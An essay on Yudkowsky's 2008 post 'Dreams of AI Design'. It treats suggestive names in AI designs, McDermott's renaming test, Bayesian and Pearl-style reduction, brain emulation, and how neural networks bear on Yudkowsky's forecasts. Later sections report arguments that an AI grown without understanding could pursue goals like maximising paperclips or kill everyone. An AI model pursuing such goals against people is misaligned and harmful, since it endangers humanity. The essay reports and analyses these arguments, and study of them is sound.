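# "Dreams of AI Design": Yudkowsky on suggestive names that explain nothing

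## What is "Dreams of AI Design", and which AI projects was it aimed at?

"Dreams of AI Design" is a short essay about how people fool themselves when they plan an artificial mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, posted it on 26 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity, and was a Research Fellow there. The essay was one of a long series of near-daily posts that later moved to the forum LessWrong. A selection of them was published in 2015 as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, where the essay appears between "Detached Lever Fallacy" and "The Design Space of Minds-in-General".

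"Dreams of AI Design" argues that a plan for a mind made of boxes with labels like "memory" or "emotion" seems to explain something only because the reader's own brain fills in what the labels leave out. It also argues that anyone who wants to build a mind has to replace each mental word with non-mental parts, specified precisely enough to predict what the result will do.

### AI projects in 2008

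Most AI researchers at the time worked on single tasks. For example, one reader who commented under the essay had written programs for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. Few researchers were interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human mental work. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, complained in 2000 that "only a small community has concentrated on general intelligence", and *Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 collection of papers, opens its preface with the remark. An AGI project was usually one person or a handful of programmers with an overall design, hoping for funding. Ben Goertzel's OpenCogPrime, one of the better organised projects, relied partly on volunteers.

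Such projects often described their code in grander terms than it deserved. Talbott (1995), in *And the Word Became Mechanical*, collected examples from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. One programmer was writing software in which the user builds "thought nodes" that point to "relation nodes", which point to further thoughts. As Talbott observed, this is a tool for making a cross-referenced outline. Another contributor presented free will as three "agents", where one lists the possible actions, a second scores them, and a third tosses a coin if there is a tie.

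LISP, a programming language from the late 1950s, was for decades the usual choice for this kind of work. Its basic element is the symbol, or token, a name that a program can store, compare with other names and put into lists. According to *The Revised Maclisp Manual*, the guide to a dialect from MIT, a symbol with a name of up to five characters takes up five words of memory (a word is the machine's basic unit of storage). It takes up one more for each table of names that contains it, and another if the program has ever given it a value. APPLE and ZXQRV therefore take up the same amount of memory, six or seven words each.

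A programmer can build a semantic network, a store of "knowledge" made of symbols with labelled links between them. Yudkowsky's example in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, posted four weeks before "Dreams of AI Design", has three links: apple is-a fruit, fruit is-a food, fruit is-a plant. With a rule for chaining is-a links, a program can infer that an apple is a food.

The main rival was the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training rather than rules a programmer wrote. The numbers set how strongly many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, affect one another. The units can all work at once, hence the phrase "massively parallel". In 2008 these networks were tiny by later standards. The Netflix competitor had recently moved some learning programs onto graphics cards and reported that they ran 20 to 100 times faster.

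### McDermott's renaming test

Drew McDermott had made the same complaint about labels 32 years earlier, in the April 1976 issue of a newsletter for AI researchers. He was then finishing a doctorate at MIT and later became a professor at Yale. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". John Haugeland reprinted the six-page paper in the 1981 anthology *Mind Design*.

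In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott ridiculed three habits and admitted to all of them himself, according to a summary by the programmer Jocelyn Paine (2009). One was believing that all would be well if only a program's modules could communicate in English. Another was describing the faults of a program's first version as if that amounted to writing the second, which discourages other people from doing the work. The third, and the one relevant here, was the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic is a name a programmer gives a piece of code as a reminder of its purpose, and it is wishful when it describes what the programmer hopes the code will do.

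Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who thinks the habit of suggestive naming is still widespread, quotes McDermott's central passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). McDermott writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is likely to mislead himself first. He suggests calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anybody still believes that it does some part of understanding. LISP programmers knew this type of name well, because the language has a command, gensym, that generates a new, meaningless symbol.

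He did not want every name to be meaningless. GPS, a celebrated early program, stood for "General Problem Solver", and Talbott quotes McDermott's view that its makers should have called it LFGNS, for "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which describes the mechanism. GPS passes the test as a solver of certain puzzles but not as a general problem solver, which seems about right. McDermott also found a program with a "story-understanding module" and, at its top level, an "ego loop".

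Here is the test on the fruit network, first with the things renamed and then with the link renamed too.

| As written | Things renamed | Link renamed too |
|---|---|---|
| apple is-a fruit | G0001 is-a G0002 | G0001 G0005 G0002 |
| fruit is-a food | G0002 is-a G0003 | G0002 G0005 G0003 |
| fruit is-a plant | G0002 is-a G0004 | G0002 G0005 G0004 |

The program runs exactly as before. If it had a rule for chaining the link, it still derives that G0001 stands in the relation G0005 to G0003. All that remains is a structure in which one symbol leads to a second, which leads to two more. Sparrow, bird, animal and egg-layer fit that structure just as well. The machine has not changed, so whatever seemed to disappear along with the word "apple" (the taste, the weight in the hand, the ability to recognise one from an unfamiliar angle) existed only in the reader.

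Yudkowsky had taken up McDermott's test in 2007, in *Truly Part of You*. The example there is McDermott's network in which HAPPINESS is-a STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott renamed only STATE-OF-MIND, which gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), and thought the result looked "much more dubious". Yudkowsky renames everything, which gives G1071(G1072, G1073). In McDermott's version, the programmer checks whether he still admires his own system. Yudkowsky instead has a stranger try to work out what the symbols refer to, and holds that the stranger will fail completely: "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back."

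This is plainly true for three links but less obvious for a database of a million, because each extra link rules out some readings, much as a long message in cipher is easier to break than a short one. But only the person who decoded the links would then understand them, and the program would be no better at picking out an apple.

In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky applies the test to people. Someone who has heard from a physicist that light is waves can answer "Waves!" when asked what light is made of. If the physicist had said "little curvy things", the listener would have repeated that without expecting anything different to happen in the world. Yudkowsky therefore suggests asking yourself how you would regenerate a piece of knowledge if you lost it, a question he was asking himself before he read McDermott. He thinks he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he forgot every proof. He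 is less sure he would notice that there was a theorem to prove if he had forgotten that too.

### The projects that the essay names

Yudkowsky lists several things that people in 2008 thought were the secret of intelligence: common-sense knowledge, massive parallelism, "creative destruction", and intuition rather than reason. Two of these ideas had large followings.

The believers in common-sense knowledge built databases of everyday facts, and Yudkowsky describes the result as "knowledge" made of LISP tokens with labels like *apple*. He does not name a system. The best known was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and worked on for almost four decades. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat* gives its aim as acquiring common-sense knowledge and using it "to think, to reason, and to understand the world". McDermott would have objected to all three verbs. Cyc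 had much more logical machinery than a bare is-a network, so the fruit example caricatures it, but the question of what connects the symbols to actual fruit applies to both.

On parallelism, Yudkowsky criticizes the sales pitch of a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain". Such a network at least does something when it runs, but he objects that the only reason for expecting it to be intelligent is that brains are parallel too.

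The only project he names is Mentifex, whose diagrams he calls a "truly epic example" of boxes and arrows with meaningful-sounding labels. Mentifex was the online name of Arthur T. Murray, an independent enthusiast in Seattle whose design goes back at least to Murray (1981), in *Know Thyself*. On 10 December 1997, Murray sent one of the diagrams to a mailing list of programmers. The drawing in Murray (1997), in *AI Diagram Tutorial*, consists entirely of keyboard characters. It has a column for visual memory on the left and one for auditory memory on the right, with lines running across and rounded boxes for nouns, verbs and syntax in between. Murray had fitted it into a string of 630 characters so that he could paste it into other people's website guestbooks.

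Murray also believed that a clever enough person could work backwards from the diagram and reinvent the whole theory of mind behind it, which is almost exactly the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim. The renaming test suggests otherwise. Without their English labels, the boxes are two columns with some ovals in between, and no reader could tell that the subject was language or minds.

Murray did write code. *AI Textbook Algorithm Steps*, his guide to building a copy of the program, describes a main loop that calls six modules in turn: Security, Sensorium, Emotion, Think, Volition and Motorium. Emotion was an empty placeholder, and Murray had not yet written Volition or Motorium. His code samples are dated 27 October 2002 and 11 March 2005, and in the later one those three modules are switched off. If the loop runs but "no behavior is apparent", Murray suggests having each module print a message,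 such as "Now in the Think module", and leaving the messages on when asking managers for money. The Think message is a clear example of a wishful mnemonic. In his *User Manual of MindForth Artificial Intelligence for Robots*, Murray nevertheless says the program became "AI-Complete" on 22 January 2008, seven months before Yudkowsky's essay.

Mentifex is easy to criticize, and one hobbyist's failure is weak evidence about what more skilled people could do with labelled designs. McDermott's examples are stronger evidence because trained researchers had built those programs and their colleagues took them seriously. McDermott ended by suggesting that people in other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults.

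### Yudkowsky's own designs and forecasts

Yudkowsky was criticising a mistake he had made himself. When a reader asked under the essay whether he was writing AI code, he answered that he had "ditched Flare years ago", referring to a programming language he had planned for AI work. He added that he would be writing code if he knew what to write, so he was working on figuring that out.

Yudkowsky's most developed design was "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a long paper from 2002 published in the 2007 AGI collection. It divides a mind into levels such as sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He returned to it in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a month after "Dreams of AI Design". In 2002, he writes, he thought he opposed human-like AI, yet he had described the levels of human thinking and proposed no others for the machine. When a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed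 this out, Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" would probably be too hard for human engineers, since they could not understand it while building it. By 2008 he regarded this reply as an excuse, because people who really understand flight can design a wing without feathers.

A science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished changed his mind, to his embarrassment. It centred on an imaginary physical effect that forced events towards a certain outcome without any thinking. He already knew of two things that steer events, human intelligence and natural selection, but had treated them as opposites. The third example made him look for what all three had in common, and he arrived at the idea of an optimization process, which squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He could define this without mental terms. When he used the idea to re-examine a goal system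 he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and that he had failed to see this for six years.

Yudkowsky's forecasts had also been bold. In a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity", he claimed that AI could bring about the Singularity, a runaway growth of intelligence, by 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of doing it himself with $100 million a year. His plan was brute force, a Manhattan Project for AI with a "heuristic soup" of rules of thumb. In the comments on the August essay, he denied ever having thought that he could build an AGI within a few years, and wrote that he had made mistakes in his reckless youth, "but that was not one of them". After Moshe Looks, another AGI researcher, pointed out the 1996 claim, Yudkowsky added a correction to his comment and said that he had no memory of the claim.

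This record makes him a credible source on how easy the error is to make, but it gives no particular reason to trust his view of the right method, and in 2008 he did not claim to have one ready. When another commenter asked what he would do with a government crash programme, he said he would turn it down. He wanted $5 million a year for ten researchers and ten students, and perhaps another $5 million a year for outside projects. With luck, he said, they would be ready to start coding in less than a decade.

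## Why does a design made of well-named parts explain nothing?

In *Dreams of AI Design*, Yudkowsky calls replacing mental terms with non-mental parts reduction, and he thinks that AI is "fundamentally about" it. Transistors do not contemplate, so a machine made of them can contemplate only if some arrangement of non-contemplating parts adds up to contemplation. A designer who has drawn a box labelled "contemplation" has not found that arrangement yet.

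Few people would dispute this when it is stated so plainly, but it is harder to explain why clever people draw the box and feel they have made progress.

### Predicting a mind by imitating it

Yudkowsky thinks having a mind is almost no help in designing one, because the brain does nearly all its work without our noticing. When you recognise a friend across the street, for example, the name comes to you without your noticing that any steps produced it.

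Yudkowsky's example is Aristotle, who explained events by their *telos*, the end they serve. Yudkowsky suggests that Aristotle was in effect asking what an object would do if it could make plans, and answering with his own brain's planning machinery, probably without realising it. Aristotle also thought that the brain cooled the blood, and that humans were calmer and more contemplative because their brains were larger.

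Yudkowsky turns this into a design for an AI, in which cooling the computer stops it from rushing into stupid things. The proposal links something physical to something mental, as a reduction would, but blood temperature doesn't help you predict what a contemplative creature will do when somebody insults it. To predict that, you put yourself in a contemplative mood, imagine the insult, and see what you feel like doing.

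Yudkowsky uses the term "empathic inference" for predicting another mind by putting your own brain into a similar state, without any model of how either brain works. Among people it is quick and fairly reliable, much as you can predict what one watch will show by looking at another. But it doesn't teach you how to build a mind, just as looking at watches doesn't teach you how to make a watch.

Yudkowsky calls a statement like "cold blood causes contemplativeness" a fake reduction because it leaves the ability as unexplained as before. Such a statement can still be true. Coffee makes people alert, which is worth knowing but doesn't help an engineer build an alert machine. If Aristotle had been right about the blood, he would have discovered the same kind of fact.

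Yudkowsky thinks the modern version, which replaces blood with neurons, is no better. In this version, lots of little neurons, all strictly electrical and chemical, combine into a complex network from which contemplativeness emerges. This amounts to drawing an arrow labelled "emergence" from a box labelled "lotsa neurons" to a box that contains only the explainer's memory of what being contemplative feels like. The sentence reads just as well with "a violent temper" in place of "contemplativeness", so you can't use it to predict which sort of brain you will get.

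When LessWrong readers revisited the old posts in 2012, one of them defended the word "emergence". The reader argued that it identifies what a thing emerges from, which focuses the question of how it does so, though it isn't close to a complete answer. That is fair, and "from neurons" does rule out blood temperature. But the word "neurons" is what rules it out, and the claim would exclude just as much without "emergently". The reader and Yudkowsky agree on how much work is left, and differ mainly on whether people who talk about emergence know it.

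### The lever and the machinery

*Detached Lever Fallacy*, posted on 31 July 2008, explains why this mistake is so easy to make. The name comes from an old science-fiction show that Yudkowsky had never seen but had heard about at a convention. In the show, evil aliens fly straight through asteroid belts by dematerialising their ships. The heroes capture one of the ships, and their captain finds a lever on the bridge, decides that it must make the ship dematerialise, pries it off and takes it home. After that, his own ship can dematerialise too.

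Words are levers of this sort. The five typed characters "apple" activate complex machinery in a reader's brain. The temporal cortex stores some generalised image that lets people recognise a new apple from an odd angle (in 2008 nobody knew quite how), and the motor cortex and cerebellum hold programs for handling one. In the fruit network, the same five characters aren't connected to any such machinery. Yudkowsky accepts that silicon could have it. In his analogy, the alien ship proves that dematerialising is possible, and someone could eventually learn how it works by studying the wreck.

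People overlook the machinery that recognises apples for two reasons. They can see or hear the word, but most don't know they have a temporal cortex. They also notice what changes, and the word comes and goes while the machinery is always on.

One reader replied to *Using examples of people being stupid*, a forum post that retells the story, with a half-joking objection. The aliens' technology is far beyond ours, so the mechanism might be in the lever after all. Perhaps they build ships to be easy to reconfigure. The reader added that somewhere a shaman who has just seen his first car is writing an essay on the "Detached CD Player Fallacy". The objection has some force, because nobody can work out where the ship's machinery is by reasoning alone. With a single word in a database, we can look inside, and we find a name and some links. A whole library of human text is a different case and needs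 its own argument.

Yudkowsky's next example comes from biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in the cold is more complicated than one that always grows it, because it needs the genes for the coat as well as a way to sense cold and a connection between the two. But people see the fur appear when the cold arrives, so they are tempted to credit the cold. Yudkowsky says that biologists argued over cases like this, and that psychologists later had the same argument about culture. To show that culture is not enough by itself, he suggests trying to raise a fish as a Mormon. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of part-languages end up speaking a creole, which has a full grammar that they could not have absorbed from the speech around them.

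Yudkowsky directed this argument at a proposal he had often heard, to make an AI kind by giving it a loving and occasionally strict upbringing. In a human child, the parents' kindness acts on dispositions that natural selection put there, such as a readiness to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. A program has none of these unless somebody supplies them. An AI whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips will still pursue that aim after being raised by loving parents. He adds that plain niceness is easier to program than niceness that depends on a good childhood, so anyone who can't program the first won't be able to program the second.

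That last step is weaker than the rest. The fur coat example shows that a single conditional response is more complicated than the same response made unconditional. But one mechanism that learned a thousand habits could well be simpler than a thousand habits written in by hand. Yudkowsky would answer that this mechanism is then the machinery, and that calling it "learning" makes it sound easier than it is. He seems to be right on the narrower question of the parents, since good treatment can only improve a system that already responds to it by improving.

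### What real reductions look like

The essay offers three examples of the real thing, and each starts from a definition that goes round in circles.

The first is evidence. Evidence justifies a belief, and to justify a belief is to make it more likely to be true, and so on, with every phrase relying on the same feeling. Bayes's theorem gets out of the circle:

odds on H after seeing E = likelihood ratio × odds on H before

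H is a hypothesis and E is an observation. The odds before the observation are P(H) / P(¬H), the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is P(E|H) / P(E|¬H), where P(E|H) means the probability of E given H. This ratio is how many times likelier E is if H is true than if H is false. Multiplying the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the observation, P(H|E) / P(¬H|E). A machine can do this multiplication without having any feelings about evidence. Strong evidence for H is then an observation with a large likelihood ratio, and an observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

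The second example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). In Pearl's story, which *The SP theory of intelligence* (2013) repeats, somebody phones you at the office to say your burglar alarm has gone off, and you rush home. Then the radio reports an earthquake nearby. You remember that an earthquake set the alarm off last time, and you worry less. Everyone reasons like this without effort, so it is hard to see that there is anything to program.

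*Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of a standard AI textbook, sets the story out as a network, with arrows running from burglary and earthquake to the alarm. In the usual numbers, the chance of a burglary is 0.001 and the chance of an earthquake is 0.002, and neither affects the other. The chance that the alarm sounds depends on both:

| | Earthquake | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.95 | 0.94 |
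| No burglary | 0.29 | 0.001 |

Suppose you know only that the alarm has sounded. The chance of an alarm was 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.94 × 0.998, or about 0.94, if there was a burglar. It was 0.29 × 0.002 + 0.001 × 0.998, or about 0.0016, if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is about 596. The odds of a burglary were 1 to 999 before the alarm and are now 596 to 999, a probability of about 37%.

Now the radio reports the earthquake. Only the left-hand column of the table applies, and the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.29, or about 3.3. The odds of a burglar become 3.3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3%. Burglars are as common as before, but the alarm is now only weak evidence of one, because an earthquake sets it off 29% of the time even without a burglar. Pearl called this "explaining away". A program with the rule "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglar" can't do it, because in ordinary logic a new fact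 never cancels a conclusion.

Yudkowsky singles out the idea of conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent if, once you know some third thing, you learn nothing more about one from the other. In the textbook example, two neighbours, John and Mary, phone when they hear your burglar alarm. If you already know the alarm is ringing, you learn nothing more about burglars from John's call. Burglary and earthquake, by contrast, are unrelated until you hear the alarm, and then they become rival explanations for it. A program that represents which variables depend directly on which others also needs far fewer numbers. The network in the alarm example needs 10 probabilities, while a full list of the possibilities needs 31. With 30 variables, each directly influenced by five others, the network needs 960 and the full list more than a billion.

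If we follow McDermott and rename every node with a meaningless symbol like G0001, the probability of G0001 still drops from 37% to 0.3%. The program really does implement the pattern of reasoning, although it contains no knowledge of burglars.

It is less clear whether Pearl's network also reduces the idea of a *cause*. The textbook chapter points out that you can build the network backwards, starting from the neighbours' calls and ending with the earthquake, and still represent exactly the same probabilities. The backwards network needs three more numbers, and some are awkward to judge, such as the chance of an earthquake given both a burglary and an alarm. So arrows from cause to effect give a smaller and more natural network, but the probabilities alone don't determine which way the arrows run.

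Yudkowsky's third example is chess. You can say that you want the program to make good moves, that good moves are the ones likely to win, and that those are the prudent ones, and still have nothing to program. Minimax search gives you a procedure you can program. Here is a small tree, with two moves for the program and two replies to each. The scores count the pieces won or lost, with a pawn worth 1, a knight 3 and a queen 9.

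| Program's move | After one reply | After the other reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the knight | +3 | −6 (the queen is lost) | −6 |
| Castle | 0 | −1 (a pawn is lost) | −1 |

The program values each move at the lowest score in its row, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. It then picks the move with the highest value, which is castling. It does not take the poisoned knight, although the word "prudent" appears nowhere in the procedure. With more time, it can apply the same two steps to longer sequences of moves.

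Each of these examples leaves questions open. A chess program can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and score the position, and counting pieces is a crude human rule for scoring. Yudkowsky similarly calls Bayes's theorem only the first step. It leaves open what a hypothesis is, given that no atom is one, and where hypotheses come from. Still, the remaining questions are smaller than the ones he started with, whereas drawing an arrow from "lotsa neurons" to "contemplativeness" leaves the original question as large as before.

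### Pointing to humans

Yudkowsky advises against giving venture capital to anyone who says their AI will do something "just like humans". He suggests telling them that you have never seen a human brain, and asking what the program does and why they expect it to do that. He writes that planes "are not kept aloft by analogies", so a plane of a given design would fly just as well if birds had never existed.

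A commenter in the 2012 discussion suggested that investors should say "Be Specific". Comparing a program to people is useful when it sets a definite target, such as a chat program that passes for human about as often as the average human does in a stated version of the Turing test. Working on small human-like tasks might also be how most people first discover that their categories are magical. This is better advice for setting goals, and it answers the half of Yudkowsky's question about what the program does, but it leaves out why anyone should expect the program to succeed. Human performance is a good standard to measure a program against, but the fact that humans can do something is no evidence that a particular program will.

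Robin Hanson raised a more serious objection in the comments on the essay. Some people hope to reach AI by whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular person's brain in fine detail and running a working copy in software. Hanson wrote that this "hardly" relies on vague analogies to brains, since it would use their abilities directly. Yudkowsky replied that it might be physically possible, but that he wouldn't advise investing in a flying machine that emulates a bird. He also mentioned the danger of destroying the world if you don't know what you are doing. Hanson answered that if planes had been hard enough to design, people might well have flown first by copying birds. He expected brain emulation within about half a century, so any other route would have to be easier than that to reach AI first.

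In a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky made the historical case at more length. He asked for one major example of engineers first reproducing a useful natural effect by copying its low-level biology without understanding it. Cars don't imitate the biochemistry of horses, and compasses don't imitate the biochemistry of pigeons. This is a reasonable argument about which method will arrive first, but it doesn't answer Hanson's main point that an emulation is not a fake reduction. An emulation's parts are neurons with measured properties, and its predictions would come from running them rather than from anybody's empathy.

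Another commenter replied more convincingly that you can't know a copied brain will work unless you know which of the brain's features to copy. Voltages might be enough, or you might also need the chemistry or even quantum events. Someone who copied a bird without understanding aerodynamics could spend years on the feathers and never get the shape of the wing right.

Hanson took this up later in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, against the physicist Richard Jones, who held that the brain's basic unit of information processing is the molecule. Hanson argues that a brain is a signal processor, which has to keep its signals largely separate from the rest of its physics. An emulator therefore needs only the few quantities that carry signals, and how each part turns inputs into outputs. He points to the 200,000 people with artificial ears. Emulating a brain this way would require much less understanding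 than explaining intelligence, but it would still require some, and an ear is far simpler than a cortex.

Which details of the brain an emulation must include is a central unresolved question, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The candidates include glial cells, gap junctions and the chemicals that modulate neurons. The report also distinguishes an emulation, which produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up.

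Work on fruit flies gives some support to each side. Researchers now have wiring diagrams of the fly's whole brain, but Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that these diagrams give the number of connections between neurons and omit their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. Even so, a 2024 simulation that gave every neuron identical settings, with a single constant tuned by trial and error, reproduced some simple behaviours. This is encouraging for Hanson, because it means a simulation can leave out much of the biology and still partly work.

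But lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that the copy is right. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked much like a fly, although worms have no legs and the team describes its creation as biologically meaningless. Mineault makes a similar complaint about the "fly brains" that people posted online in September 2026, playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. In several of them, a flexible trained program sits on top of the wiring diagram, and the diagram is irrelevant. The box labelled "brain" holds data from a real brain, but the label can still lead people to credit that data with work that another part of the program is doing.

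## Must we understand intelligence before we can build it?

In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone would build a mind without first finding out what intelligence is. He had already made the case in *Artificial Addition*, a parable posted in November 2007. The people in it add by instinct, much as we recognise faces. They can tell that seven sheep and six sheep make thirteen, but they don't know how they do it and haven't worked out the rules of arithmetic. Their philosophers write "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen" and feel that they have captured something.

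Pocket calculators in this world contain a table of sums that experts typed in for numbers from zero to one hundred. If you enter 200 + 200, you get an error message. The leading experts think it will take at least a century before a calculator can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

### What the calculators lack

An addition table for 0 to 100 needs 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. Extending it to 1,000 takes about a million entries, and it still fails at 1,001 + 1. The calculator makers treat "twenty-one" as a token with no internal structure, so they have to enter every fact about it separately.

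Yudkowsky points out that a computer chip can add large numbers because it stores each one as an ordered row of 32 bits, which are ones and zeros. Each place is worth twice the place to its right, so 21 is 10101 (16 + 4 + 1) and 16 is 10000. To add them, the chip works through the columns from right to left, counts the ones in each column, including any it has carried, and applies four rules:

| Ones in the column | Write | Carry |
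|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

For 21 + 16, the first four columns from the right give 1, 0, 1 and 0, with nothing to carry. The fifth has two ones, so the chip writes 0 and carries 1 into a sixth. The result is 100101, which is 32 + 4 + 1 = 37. The same rules turn 11001000 + 11001000 into 110010000, or 200 + 200 = 400. With enough columns, the rules add any two whole numbers, and they work just as well if you call the two bits G0001 and G0002.

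Yudkowsky draws two morals. First, it is dangerous to believe things you couldn't regenerate from your own knowledge. The calculators were like tape recorders, playing back sums that people had worked out by a process the machines didn't contain. Second, it is dangerous to avoid confronting a basic confusion. People who say that arithmetic must "emerge" or that it is unknowable avoid admitting that they are missing an insight that somebody could have. His example from real AI is the dozens of awkward logics that researchers proposed for problems like the burglar alarm before Pearl found the right mathematics. He concludes that an idea won't work until you know it will.

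### The remedies that worked

The characters in the parable suggest many ways to build a machine that adds, but none of them suggests finding out what addition is. Some want to store more sums until common sense appears. Others want a machine that learns how numbers are related by looking at sets of apples, as children do, or one that understands ordinary language and learns arithmetic from the Web. Others propose evolving an adding machine, letting arithmetic emerge from the bottom up, or scanning a whole brain. One wants to wait for a computer as powerful as a brain, which he predicts will arrive between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning on 27 April 2031. Another says that neural networks are just like the brain, and that you can train them to add without understanding how they do it.

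Today's AI came from learning from the Web, training networks that nobody understands, and using far more computing power. Its basis is the language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Given a passage, usually from the internet, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts each number in the network slightly, in whichever direction would have made the real next word more likely, and repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody programs in any rules of grammar or arithmetic. Companies then train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks.

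These systems have gone well beyond a twelve-year-old's arithmetic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

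Yudkowsky also misjudged the importance of computing power. In the comments on "Dreams of AI Design", he wrote that he didn't think hardware was holding AGI back at all, because it would be a tremendous challenge just to make proper use of a billion operations per second. Another commenter thought that full intelligence would require processing vast amounts of raw, unlabelled data on fast machines, and that statistical learning from such data was "about to open new doors". This is what happened, except that text came first, rather than the video and audio the commenter had in mind. Yudkowsky's remark may still be true of some better design that nobody has found.

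### What the success of neural networks refutes

The essays of 2007 and 2008 tend to make three claims together: that labels explain nothing, that a design won't work if nobody understands why it should, and that a design nobody understands is unsafe even if it works.

Neural networks refute the claim that designs nobody understands won't work, but not the claim about labels. Calling these networks brain-like for decades didn't make them more capable; data, computing power and better training methods eventually did. The billions of numbers inside a language model have no labels, so the renaming test doesn't apply to them. The fruit network couldn't recognise an apple despite its excellent names, but a modern model can describe a photograph of one without any. We can't see how it does this by reading its numbers, though, so a working system doesn't necessarily give us an explanation.

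The claim about safety appears most clearly in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky posted on 7 December 2008. It opens with a conversation in which a man with no technical background says that neural networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes the network work. He adds that even if you could build an AI without understanding how it works, you couldn't predict that anything good would come of it, and for all you knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

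The essay goes on to list five ways of trying to build AI without understanding intelligence:

- run the best neural networks on a computer as powerful as a brain
- wait for the internet to become complex enough to wake up
- store an enormous number of common-sense facts
- copy a human brain part by part
- evolve an AI by simulated natural selection

Yudkowsky concedes that copying a brain and simulating evolution would both work eventually, though the simulation might need a computer the size of the Moon. He does not say the same of neural networks.

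LessWrong readers argued in 2023 about how wrong Yudkowsky was about this. One defended him by saying he never denied that networks solve problems, only said that it is bad not to know how. A critic answered that he had plainly expected them to fall short without a theory of intelligence, and that readers shouldn't hunt for an interpretation that makes him technically right. The critic seems to have the stronger argument, since "Artificial Addition" flatly states that an idea won't work until you know it will. The critic also gave a good counterexample. The Montgolfier brothers' balloons flew even though the brothers thought that smoke, rather than heat, lifted them.

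Another reader suggested that people don't really build these systems, because the training procedure does most of the building, using huge amounts of data and computing. This helps explain where the forecast went wrong. Yudkowsky already accepted that a blind search could produce intelligence, since evolution had done it. But evolution keeps the random changes that help, whereas training calculates how to adjust all of a network's numbers at once to reduce the error. That makes the search far more efficient, and he apparently underestimated how much it could find with a computer much smaller than the Moon.

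Robin Hanson's reply to the essay has held up better. He wrote that some systems are just "a mass of details", which you have to master one by one, and that the record of great insights in AI didn't look encouraging. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate questions. But Hanson missed that text from the Web could be both raw data and inherited knowledge. A day before his reply, he had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and said that an AI would need to inherit large chunks of what humans already know.

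*The world where LLMs are possible* (LLMs are large language models), a LessWrong essay from July 2023, argues that the parable itself is flawed. Learning a language is an absurd detour if all you want is addition, because addition is much simpler than language and doesn't include it. But language and the ability to generalise from examples are both parts of intelligence, so a machine that acquires them has made some progress towards it. The parable fits only if intelligence, like addition, follows from one simple principle. The essay suggests that Yudkowsky believed this and expected the principle to come from Bayesian reasoning. This is a good diagnosis of the metaphor, and the essay adds that he might still be right about the principle. Language models show only that there is a route to intelligence that doesn't require anyone to know it.

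### Yudkowsky's later position

In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky said that nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do, and he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two major breakthroughs away. The remark about the orphans became the main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. They argue that companies grow their AI systems instead of designing them, and therefore can't choose what the systems will want. If anyone uses such methods to make an AI far more capable than people, they expect it to kill everyone.

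Yudkowsky still thinks that people could understand intelligence. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the book's companion website, argues that things that happen repeatedly usually happen for a reason. Roughly the same genes that gave people brains able to chip handaxes also gave them brains that invented farming and nuclear reactors, which suggests there is some regularity for science to find. He no longer thinks people must understand intelligence to build a mind, but he still thinks they must understand it to build one safely.

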